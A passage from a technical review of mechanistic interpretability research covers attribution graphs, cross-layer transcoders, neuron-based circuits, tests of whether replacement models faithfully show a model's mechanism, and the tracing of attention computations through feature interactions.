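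JumpReLU is the only nonlinearity left. If t has a threshold of 1 and a pre-activation of 2, its activation is also 2. Without s, the pre-activation drops to 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the activation becomes 0. The edge of 1.6 correctly gives the change in the pre-activation, but the activation changes by 2.

This structure limits what a single feature can compute. Suppose a feature should activate only when two numbers add up to 5. Its pre-activation is an amount that depends on the first number plus an amount that depends on the second, so its values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its values for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two values both exceed the threshold, at least one of the other two must as well, and the feature wrongly activates for a sum of 4 or 6. The model therefore needs an intermediate step. Ameisen and colleagues found such steps in Haiku's graph for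 36 + 59, including a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which feeds features for sums ending in 5.

The part of w that comes from the residual stream alone is the same for every prompt, like the dot products between transcoder features. These weights are not a reliable map of the whole model because many are interference. In a sample from the 18-layer model, a significant proportion of even the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

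### Pruning the graph

A short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the logits along all paths. They take the absolute value of each edge's weight and divide it by the total for all edges entering the same node, so each node's incoming weights add up to 1.

Suppose a logit receives 3 from feature X and −1 from feature Y. Their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. If a token supplies half of the input to X and none of the input to Y, its influence on the logit is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. With all the shares in a matrix A, the influence along paths of every length is

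B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The default settings keep the most influential nodes that together account for 80% of the total influence, then the edges that carry 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and about one in 500 of the edges, while reducing the behaviour explained by 20%.

The table shows the trade-off for a prompt that the model completes with the acronym "IASG". The completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from the nodes in the graph, counting pruned nodes as errors.

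| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Using absolute values stops the method from overlooking features that lower a logit. But the method then also counts two edges of 5 and −5 into the same node as important, even though they cancel out.

### How the model writes "DAG"

Ameisen and colleagues use a made-up organisation to show how to read a graph. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with the single token "DAG". The model can't have memorised this acronym, so it must build the acronym from the words.

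The pruned graph still has many features with nearly the same role. For instance, three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the fact that the word begins with D matters here. The researchers group such features by hand into supernodes and add up the edges between the groups.

The simplified graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features at each word identify it. Attention heads carry this information to the last position, where it activates features for writing the word's initial in the right place, such as D first or A second. These feed features for writing "DA" and then "DAG", which raise the logit for "DAG". Each word also has a direct edge to the logit, which goes through attention heads but no further MLP features. Other features indicate that the text is partway through an acronym starting with N.

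Reversing the sign of the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, as the graph predicted. "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the word mainly affects where heads attend, which a graph with frozen attention patterns can't show.

### Graphs for models that use images

The same method works when some inputs are images. Yang and colleagues applied it to Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model from Google that converts each picture into 256 image tokens and processes them together with the text. They used a separate transcoder for each of the 34 layers, with at most 48 active features per token. Features on image tokens are hard to label because the tokens aren't words, so the researchers also mapped which parts of the picture each token drew on.

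The researchers found that features combining visual and semantic concepts appear only in the higher layers. They tested the circuits by changing features in the version of the model that contained the transcoders, which is weaker evidence about the original model than testing the original directly.

*DifFRACT* traces circuits in FLUX.1[schnell], which turns noise into a picture in four steps. Text and image tokens have separate MLP layers but attend to each other, so once the attention patterns are frozen, a path can run from a feature on a word in the prompt to a feature on a patch of the picture. The graphs reproduce a known shift over the four steps, from computation driven by the prompt to computation driven by the image.

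Each graph explains the pre-activation of one feature at one position and one step, rather than a whole image. It covers 16 of the model's 57 blocks and takes about 40 minutes on a powerful GPU. Explaining the pre-activation works even when the feature is inactive. Ameisen and colleagues' graphs normally leave out inactive features, so they can miss cases where the model's answer depends on a feature being suppressed.

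### Graphs on raw neurons

Training CLTs takes a lot of compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, questioned whether researchers need to train a replacement. They used the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B as nodes, which requires no extra training and leaves no error terms.

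As in the other graphs, they freeze attention patterns and normalisation denominators. Llama's neurons need two more rules, because each neuron computes SiLU(g) × u, where g and u are linear functions of the stream. The activation function SiLU multiplies g by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on g. The first rule freezes that number, which leaves a plain product. Multiplying each factor by its gradient would count this product twice. For 3 × 4 = 12, each factor would get a credit of 12. The second rule halves each credit to 6, so the two add up to 12, although removing either factor would still lower the output by the full 12.

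About 200 neurons were enough for the model to prefer the correct verb after sentence openings such as "The parents", which it should continue with "are" instead of "is". When the researchers replaced the activations of all other neurons with their averages, the model kept nearly all of this preference. Replacing only those 200 removed nearly all of it. SAE circuits needed about as many features.

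Earlier studies had found neurons less efficient partly because they used the MLP layer's output as the baseline. Circuits built from individual entries of that output were about 100 times larger than circuits built from neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest that the activation function encourages the model to use neurons as units because it acts on each one separately, while nothing similar favors the individual entries of the output.

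They also traced "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and found 257 important neurons. From these they picked 23 with clear descriptions, in groups for concepts such as Texas, Dallas and saying a capital. The groups match those that Anthropic researchers had found with CLT features in a different model. Because they picked the 23 by hand, the match shows that such neurons exist, but not that the whole circuit falls into such clear groups.

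It isn't clear which units are better. Ameisen and colleagues reported that CLTs beat neurons on all their measures, but they had set weakly active neurons to zero because these are harder to interpret. Arora and colleagues object that the obvious comparison would keep all the neurons and run the same tracing method on them. Their benchmark compares neurons with SAEs, so neither paper compares a CLT with the full set of neurons using the same tracing method.

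Neuron graphs are also too large for a person to read easily. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, automatically groups neurons by the input tokens that drive them and the logits they affect. Language models write and score the labels. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites further evidence of sparse neuron computation in the more recent Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

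### MLP layers that expand exactly

A model can also use an MLP layer that has an exact expansion. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied layers that multiply two linear functions of the input with no activation function:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

Each output is a sum over pairs of inputs. If both linear functions simply add up the contributions 3 and −2 from the opening example, the output is

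(3 − 2)² = 9 − 6 − 6 + 4 = 1

The terms add up exactly on every prompt, and nothing is frozen. However, some terms depend jointly on two inputs, as in the expansion of attention scores.

The number of pairs is a problem. With 768 inputs, each output has 295,296 distinct pairs. Pearce and colleagues simplify them by putting the weights for one output into a symmetric matrix and finding its eigenvectors v_i and eigenvalues λ_i. The output then becomes

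Σ_i λ_i (v_i · x)²

which has one term per eigenvector and no terms that mix them. In a model that classifies handwritten digits, a few eigenvectors for each digit preserved almost all of the accuracy. In a language model, the researchers found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the next word after "not".

They report that bilinear layers reach the same loss as the usual gated layers for the same training time, and a slightly higher loss for the same amount of data. So the design is practical, but it doesn't help with existing models. Each added layer also doubles the maximum number of factors in a term, so two bilinear layers produce terms with up to four factors and twelve produce terms with up to 4,096. The expansion stays exact at any depth, but it is readable only for a layer or two.

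### Transformers with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues kept the activation functions but removed most of the connections. They trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, which makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

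For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task while all other nodes were held at their average values. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits from an ordinary model with the same training loss.

One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, using 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. At the opening quotation mark, one neuron in the first MLP layer responds to either kind of mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
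2. In a later layer, a head uses the first neuron's output as its key, so the final position attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron's output as its value and copies it to the final position, where it raises the logit of the matching mark.

This circuit explains where the head attends and what information it moves. The circuit's two neurons and the head's key and value channels have only 41 connections in the whole network, nine of which are in the circuit.

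Another circuit gave the researchers a prediction to test. The model chooses between closing a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. A longer list should dilute the average and cause errors. This happened in the complete model as well as in the circuit, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that these models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and that they have not kept them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, using learned maps to translate activations between the two, but they call those results preliminary.

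## Whether a linear graph shows the model's own mechanism, 2025 to 2026

An attribution graph includes error terms, so it always matches the original model's output on the prompt it was built for. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the match is guaranteed only on that prompt. The match is therefore weak evidence that the graph and the model reach the output in the same way.

Suppose an MLP layer computes x² and its replacement has one feature that computes 2x. At x = 3, the layer outputs 9 and the feature outputs 6, so the error term is 3. If x rises to 5, the layer outputs 25, but the replacement, with its error term fixed, outputs only 10 + 3 = 13. Even 6x − 9, which matches the layer's value and slope at x = 3, would output 21. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges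 farther away. They use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean how closely the replacement's responses to perturbations match the original model's.

The usual scores for graphs don't measure whether a graph shows the model's own mechanism. The completeness score, introduced earlier for pruned graphs, looks at each node separately and measures how much of its input comes from sources other than error nodes. The stricter replacement score measures how much of the influence on the logit starts at the tokens rather than at error nodes. If error nodes supply 10% of every node's input and every path has four edges, completeness is 0.9 but the replacement score is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

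Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, compared four cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B-Base. The best CLT had average scores of 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement. The CLT with the worst reconstruction error had the second-best replacement score, which they attribute to its larger number of active features.

Error nodes can also hide a mismatch between a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and the model it is used to analyze. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) describes an experiment that changed one fact in a model's weights but kept the CLT trained on the unedited model. On prompts about that fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, but completeness fell by only about 0.06 because the error nodes made up for what the old CLT no longer captured.

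### Perturbing both models

To test faithfulness, Ameisen and colleagues ablated each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. A feature's influence on the logits, summed over all paths, predicted the change in the model's output better than its direct edge or its activation did. For pairs of features, they compared the first feature's influence on the second with how much the second's activation changed when they ablated the first. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly. This comparison used absolute values, so it didn't test whether the graph predicted the direction of each change.

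Interventions on a CLT feature need care because it writes to several layers. If its effect on layer 2 would normally cause part of its effect on layer 3, adding both by hand counts that part twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching:

1. Choose a range of layers and calculate the MLP outputs there with the feature changed.
2. Hold the MLP outputs in that range at these values.
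3. Let the later MLP layers recompute, with the attention patterns frozen.

This makes some successful predictions almost automatic. Suppose a graph runs from feature A to B to C and then to a token. Changing A adds a known vector to the residual stream, and B reads the stream with another known vector, so B will almost certainly change as predicted. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that only the later effects, on C and the token, really test the graph.

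They also applied the same perturbations to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the resulting changes layer by layer. The perturbations included random vectors, features' encoder vectors and changes to upstream features. One layer later, the two models' changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If that error is measured relative to the squared length of the original model's change, a cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. So most of the error at this distance was in direction, and the sizes were about right.

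The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the predicted sizes, which were worse for larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the normalisation scales are frozen and don't adjust when a perturbation increases the norm of the residual stream. Per-layer transcoders predicted directions about as well as CLTs. Both models had frozen attention patterns, so these results exclude any error from changes in attention.

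*DifFRACT* reports a related ablation test in its image-generating model, with fidelity it considers comparable to that of the CLT graphs.

Tests of particular mechanisms were more encouraging. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for the final 6 in "36+59", Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last digit. But inhibiting the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6. They call their validation very coarse. They usually changed whole groups of features at once, often setting them to the negative of their normal values, and chose the layer range with the largest effect. Such tests can succeed even if the graph predicts individual effects poorly.

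### A transcoder that memorises an input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed how a transcoder can learn the wrong mechanism even for a very simple layer. The layer takes the absolute value of each coordinate:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder trained on random inputs, most of whose coordinates could be zero, learned almost exactly these two features per coordinate. Olah then replaced 5% of the inputs with one repeated point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder now learned an extra feature that responds to p and writes p:

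ReLU(λ p · x − b) p

The original layer has no special mechanism for p, but the transcoder learned one because of the sparsity penalty. The correct solution needs three active features at p, while the memorised solution needs only one. The features for the three coordinates also shifted so that they stayed inactive at p. Whether the extra feature formed depended on the amount of repetition multiplied by the strength of the penalty.

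With λ = 1 and b = 2, the extra feature outputs exactly (1, 1, 1, 0, …) at p. If the first coordinate falls to 0.5, the original layer's first three outputs are 0.5, 1 and 1, but the feature's are all 0.5. The feature therefore matches the layer's output at p but not its derivatives there.

Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, the matrices of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Comparing the full matrices would take a lot of computation, but comparing their products with random vectors gives the same penalty on average. The penalty removed the memorised feature, but the features for the three coordinates remained slightly distorted.

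A transcoder could satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but are barely active. Matching the model's derivatives perfectly may also be undesirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons, those neurons also respond slightly to other concepts, and their derivatives include these side effects. Olah describes the note as very preliminary.

The Jacobians of real transcoders are a poor match for those of the original MLPs. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, measured a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the two in one layer of Gemma 3 4B. Almost all of the agreement came from features that each closely copy a single neuron. These features alone scored as well as the full transcoder, while the rest together scored about 0.05.

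Sparsity partly explains the low total, since a few active features can't reproduce all of a layer's derivatives. But in late layers, a small set of the most active original neurons matched the Jacobian at least as well as the transcoder. This supports Arora and colleagues' case for building graphs from neurons. The other features also depended heavily on the random starting weights. When Shabalin and Piotrowski twice trained a transcoder with about a million features, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other run, and roughly half of those were copies of neurons. However, they tested only derivatives, not the larger changes researchers make when steering a model.

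### Skipping the middle step

A per-layer transcoder has to predict each layer's output from that layer's actual input, which limits how far its mechanism can differ from the model's. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has more freedom because an early feature can write directly to the output of a much later layer. Lange and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* that the training objective rewards CLTs for using this freedom to skip intermediate steps.

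They built a two-layer network that outputs 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d, where each input is 1 or −1. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and c are 1 and b and d are −1, then e, g and i are all 1. If we then change c to −1, g and i become 0.

With enough sparsity pressure, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reproduced both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. Four recognised the four input combinations for which the answer is 1, and the other four recognised cases where one of the pairs was equal. Per-layer transcoders learned the two separate steps.

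The two accounts predict different results if someone intervenes between the layers. In the first example above, removing e from the original network changes i from 1 to 0. According to the CLT, i should stay at 1, because nothing that produces i reads e.

Lange and colleagues explain the shortcut by how training penalizes features. The usual penalty depends on the combined length of a feature's decoder vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the combined length is √4 = 2, whereas four separate features that each write one of these vectors would have a total length of 4. Some CLTs instead limit the number of active features, so writing to extra layers doesn't count toward the limit.

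Two measurements suggest that something similar happens in language models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained on the same objective had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the top logit in CLT graphs came from the first two layers, while in per-layer graphs they built up steadily with depth.

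The two methods also gave different explanations for how Gemma predicts "sell" in the MIT software licence. The CLT graph looked like pure memorisation. The per-layer graph combined features for words about selling with features for lists of present-tense verbs. Inhibiting the verb features changed "sell" to "selling". It had a similar effect on an invented licence, so these features aren't specific to the memorised text. Lange and colleagues concede that they don't know the true mechanism and that the CLT could be right here.

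One commenter on the original online post asked for inputs, such as values other than 1 and −1, on which the toy network and its CLT give different outputs. The commenter argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. An author replied that matching outputs don't establish faithfulness, since two methods of multiplication can always give the same answer and still use different steps. Another commenter suggested that the CLT might simply have missed a feature in the licence example. The author answered that the training objective makes such omissions systematic.

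The post proposed adding up the decoder lengths separately for each layer, so that writing to four layers would carry a penalty of 4 instead of 2. A commenter who had tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers.

Later results support part of the argument. Zhuo and colleagues' CLT had an average of ten active features per layer, but the number could vary between layers. Layer 3 averaged 13.8, although it was easy to reconstruct, and the last layer averaged only 0.9. But layer 16, one of the hardest to reconstruct, had the most, so the features had not simply collapsed into the first layers. In two other CLTs, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any original neuron. They consider this preliminary evidence that these cross-layer connections are unfaithful.

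### The greater-than task again

Researchers can also check a graph by applying the method to a behaviour they already understand. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, does this with the greater-than task that Hanna and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had 589,824 features, with an average of 79 active per token, and its replacement model predicted 59% of tokens correctly.

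The researchers chose features from the graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They then varied the start year and calculated which end years each feature directly favoured. Some results resembled the earlier circuit. Influential features in later layers favoured larger numbers, and on ordinary text they responded just before large values in a sequence.

The match was only partial:

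| Feature's effect on the end year | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Favours years above about 60 | Nearly any start year, even 90 |
| Favours years from about 10 to 30 | Start years 6 to 14 only |
| Favours years around 11 | Start year 11 only |
| Favours small numbers, contrary to the task | Start years below 27 |
| Favours even numbers | Odd start years |

Several of the CLT features look more like entries in a lookup table than the neurons Hanna and colleagues studied, which responded more systematically to the start year. The feature for even numbers, which was a surprise, also responds before the second half of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons", so Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites.

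These differences don't show that the CLT is wrong. Choosing features from a single prompt favours features that work only near 11, and Goodfire suggests that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The calculation also treats each feature in isolation, although a CLT feature can act through other features.

### Graphs as hypotheses

Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath (2025), in *The Circuits Research Landscape*, defend attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses. Mechanisms in language models are often hard to guess, so researchers need a way to look for them without deciding in advance what to test. A graph can be useful for this even if parts of it are wrong, and researchers can then check the mechanisms it suggests by intervening on the model.

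Interventions are a partly independent check on the graph. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that the features belong to the transcoder, but researchers measure how changing them affects the original model. When they replace the Texas feature with one for California, the model answers "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". A graph that misrepresented the model would tend to predict such effects incorrectly.

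But this check can miss a step that the CLT skips. In Lange and colleagues' toy network, changing an input can change the answer whether or not the effect passes through the middle layer, so intervening at the start of the path would seem to confirm the CLT's shortcut. Lange and colleagues recommend interrupting what one layer passes to the next, which distinguishes an effect that passes through the middle layer from one that bypasses it.

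The same 2025 review, by researchers from five organisations, reports that several groups reproduced many of the original findings. It also describes limits that interventions don't remove. For example, a graph for 57 + 39 shows how the model added those two numbers, but not how it adds in general. Other research suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but transcoders split this structure into separate features for particular combinations of digits.

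### Replacements that respond more like the model

Training a replacement to match the final output more closely doesn't necessarily produce better graphs. Contributors to the review jointly fine-tuned a set of GPT-2 transcoders on the full model's predictions. The KL divergence from the original output fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705.

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (2025), changed the units instead. Their replacement for an MLP layer, called a MOLT, computes

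f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

Here φ is a gating activation function that leaves most transforms inactive. When transform t is active, it multiplies the stream by the matrix U_t V_t. A transcoder feature can write only along one fixed vector, but a transform of rank 32 can carry up to 32 independent directions at once. The researchers used ranks from 32 to 512.

In the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, even the smallest MOLTs gave lower error at the same sparsity than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. In the 18-layer research model, the MOLTs' Jacobians were also substantially closer to the original layer's. Larger transcoders matched the layer's Jacobian less closely than smaller ones did, while the match for MOLTs was more stable across sizes. This advantage comes partly from the architecture, since a transcoder with 50 active features has a Jacobian of rank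 at most 50, whereas 50 active transforms can give a much higher rank.

But MOLTs are harder to interpret than transcoders. People can interpret what activates a transform about as well as what activates a transcoder feature, but the transform's effect on the residual stream is less clear. Because a transform has no fixed output vector, it can't serve as an ordinary node in an attribution graph. The researchers instead used sparse autoencoder features as nodes and labelled each edge with the transforms that carried it. Some transforms performed recognisable computations. Others seemed redundant, such as a "France" transform that connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature.

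## Explaining attention patterns instead of freezing them, 2025 to 2026

A better replacement for the MLP layers doesn't help with attention, because an attribution graph holds every attention pattern at the values it had on the prompt. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a short text about visits to an Aunt Sally, ending "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". In the attribution graph, a strong edge runs from features on the first "Sally" straight to the "Sally" logit. The graph shows that the model copied the name, but not why it attended to that token rather than another. Kamath and colleagues say this gap makes the graph useless on many prompts, because the choice of where to attend is the crux of the computation.

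Freezing attention patterns is still common. ADAG, the 2026 tracer from Arora and colleagues, stops gradients through the query and key paths, so its graphs can't show what caused an attention pattern.

### From attention scores to attention weights

The attention score is bilinear, so we can expand it into a sum. The attention weight is harder to explain because it comes from applying a softmax to the scores.

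Suppose a head's scores for two positions are 4 and 0. The first position's weight is e⁴/(e⁴ + 1), or 0.982. If we remove whatever contributed the 4, both scores are 0 and the weight falls to 0.5, a drop of 0.482. The gradient estimate of this drop is just 0.07. The slope at a weight of p is p(1 − p), which here is 0.982 × 0.018, or about 0.018, and the estimate multiplies that slope by the change of 4.

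The softmax is saturated at this point, with the weight so close to 1 that small changes in the score barely move it, although a large change does move it. A method that relies on a single gradient therefore underrates the inputs that produce a head's strongest attention.

Attention weights also sum to one, as in the one-layer models, so a new token with a high score can lower the first position's weight without changing that position's score.

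### Scores as sums over pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues started with the scores. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the residual stream at every layer, which let them write each stream vector as a sum of active features, a bias and an error. Substituting these sums on both sides of the score gives

score(i, j) = Σ_f Σ_g a_f b_g (d_fᵀ W_QK d_g) + terms with biases and errors

Here a_f is the activation of feature f at the current position i, b_g is the activation of feature g at the source position j, and d_f and d_g are the features' decoder vectors. If the model normalises the stream first, they replace that step with a linear approximation. They call the result a QK attribution. The algebra is the same as in the 2021 expansion of attention scores, with features in place of heads. Ge and colleagues had already multiplied features through the QK circuit in 2024.

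If two positions each have 100 active features, there are 10,000 feature pairs between them. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out this quadratic growth. It also describes features whose behaviour depends on the balance between positive and negative pairs at each position, so no single pair gives a usable rule for them.

In practice, a few kinds of pair often stand out. When Kamath and colleagues changed the aunt's name to "Mary Sue" and ended the prompt with "Aunt Mary", Haiku predicted "Sue". Two interactions directed attention there. A "Mary" feature in the query matched a "token after 'Mary'" feature in the key, and features for the name of an aunt or uncle matched each other. With made-up numbers, the table of contributions might look like this:

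| | Key: token after "Mary" (activation 3) | Key: aunt or uncle's name (activation 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" (activation 2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 0 |
| Query: aunt or uncle's name (activation 1) | 0 | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |

The contributions add up to a score of 4. As in the 2021 expansion, the softmax prevents us from dividing up the attention weight in the same way.

The cross terms, such as "Mary" with an aunt's name, are zero in the table because Kamath and colleagues saw no strong contributions from them. A single pair of query and key directions couldn't produce this table, because any pair that gave both large entries would also give nonzero cross terms. The head therefore makes at least two separate comparisons. Kamath and colleagues also found others, including one between the query's bias and general features for names, which suggests that these heads tend to attend to names whatever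 the current token is.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

Researchers have to know which head to examine before they can use a QK attribution. An edge in an ordinary attribution graph adds up all the routes through attention heads between two features, which may be many layers apart. If five attention layers of 12 heads lie between them, there are 13⁵, or 371,293, routes, even without counting the positions they could pass through.

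Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing features at every layer, so that each edge spans one layer and no route goes through more than one head. They call this checkpointing. The contribution of head h to an edge, its head loading, is then

a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_OV v_s) × (h's attention weight from the target's position to the source's)

where a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, v_s and v_t are their vectors, and W_OV belongs to head h. Suppose a_s is 2, a_t is 1 and the middle factor is 1 for two heads. If their attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1, their loadings are 1.8 and 0.2, and the first head is the one whose attention needs explaining.

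Checkpointing has drawbacks. Kamath and colleagues tried two designs that add features for the attention layers, but reconstruction errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. They settled on SAEs for the residual stream at each layer and used gradients to measure the edges between neighbouring layers. Without transcoders, the edges through MLP layers are no longer linear. Each of these edges gives the MLP's slope on one prompt, and it may be hard to interpret or may not hold on another prompt.

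### What the queries and keys matched

In the Aunt Sally prompt, the loadings pointed to a small set of heads. Their scores combined two interactions, one that raised them for any name and one that raised them for the names of aunts and uncles. To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the aunt-or-uncle features on "Sally" only in the input to the keys of selected heads. The model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

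They had to change about 3–10% of the model's heads to get this result. They suspect that other heads start attending to "Sally" when the usual ones stop, as in the Hydra effect. When they froze the patterns of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

Information about "Aunt" also has to reach the first "Sally". The heads that carry it match "first name" features in the query with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." in the key. These heads therefore seem to depend partly on content, whereas the previous-token heads of the 2021 models worked by position. Position should still matter, since "Sally" should attend to the nearest title when there are several, but Kamath and colleagues left this for later work.

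In another example, Haiku answers "grand" (big) when asked in French for the opposite of "petit" (small). Suppressing "opposite" features in the queries made the model predict "petit" itself or near-synonyms such as "faible". *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in a model with sparser attention, where a few heads carry information about "large" to a later position and their value and output matrices turn it into a representation of "small".

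A multiple-choice question is a harder test because the model must choose among similar options. Kamath and colleagues asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The earlier graph showed only that "B" features raised the "B" logit. The new attributions showed that "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B attracted attention from the final position. Part of this effect came from the query's bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers whatever the context. The effect was stronger when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Suppressing the "correct answer" features on B and adding them to A or C changed the model's answer.

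This explains how the model finds the option it has marked as correct, but doesn't fully explain how it marks that option. The features that mark it seemed to combine "1945" with "end of World War II", but error nodes obscured the inputs from other tokens.

The most surprising case was a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. Haiku answers "Yes", or "No" if the question says "red". The researchers found no clear evidence that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the stated colour. In both versions, features on "banana" fed later features at the colour word, and the differences between the inputs didn't explain why those later features were "plausible properties of things" for yellow and "discordant statements" for red.

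Kamath and colleagues explained this by looking at individual heads. A set of concordance heads carried the edge for "yellow", and a different set of discordance heads carried it for "red". The pair "yellow" and "banana" raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, and "red" and "banana" did the opposite. A graph that adds up all the heads does not show this split.

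To test the account, they weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of one such head could also change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" took larger interventions, perhaps because several things have to match before the model answers "Yes".

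The same heads respond to arithmetic. For "18+5=23?", a feature for numbers five apart matched the "5", and the model answered "Yes". For "18+6=23?", the effects on the two sets of heads reversed. Here too, the model seems to check a property of the sum without first computing it. Kamath and colleagues call their account of these heads preliminary because they don't know how many kinds of property the heads can check.

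### Familiar heads in terms of features

The 2021 analysis of small models had no way to find features, so it relied on eigenvalues to identify copying and induction. Olah returned to that analysis in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal research notes. For any feature X, he defines two related features. One, prev(X), means that X was present at the previous token. The other, say(X), makes the model produce an output that would activate X. The standard heads then have simple descriptions:

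| Head and circuit | What it connects |
|---|---|
| Copying head, OV circuit | X at the attended token to say(X) |
| Previous-token head, OV circuit | X at the attended token to prev(X) |
| Induction head, QK circuit | X in the query to prev(X) in the key |
| Induction head, OV circuit | X at the attended token to say(X) |

If we list the features X along one side of a table and the features say(X) along the other, a copying head's large entries should lie on the diagonal. In a small model, the token embeddings and unembeddings roughly stand in for these two lists, so Elhage and colleagues' matrix W_U W_h W_E is close to diagonal for a copying head, with mostly positive eigenvalues. With features, we can read the diagonal directly, so we aren't misled when the eigenvalues are positive but a token lowers its own logit. Olah expects copying heads to show this pattern, but the table doesn't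 report measurements from a particular model.

An induction head in Claude 3.5 Haiku fits this description well. It appears in *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for examining heads over a wide range of text. In a poem, the head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", even though "gleam" hasn't appeared before. The query has a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key has one for a line break after an "ee" sound, so in Olah's terms X is the sound. The OV circuit then copies as usual and promotes another line break. A test that checks only for repeated tokens would miss this kind of induction.

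### Replacing the attention layer

QK attributions take the model's heads as given, but a head may not be the right unit. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, tried to find better units with multitoken transcoders, which imitate an attention layer in the way that a transcoder imitates an MLP layer. Each feature works in three steps:

1. An encoder computes the feature's activation at every source position.
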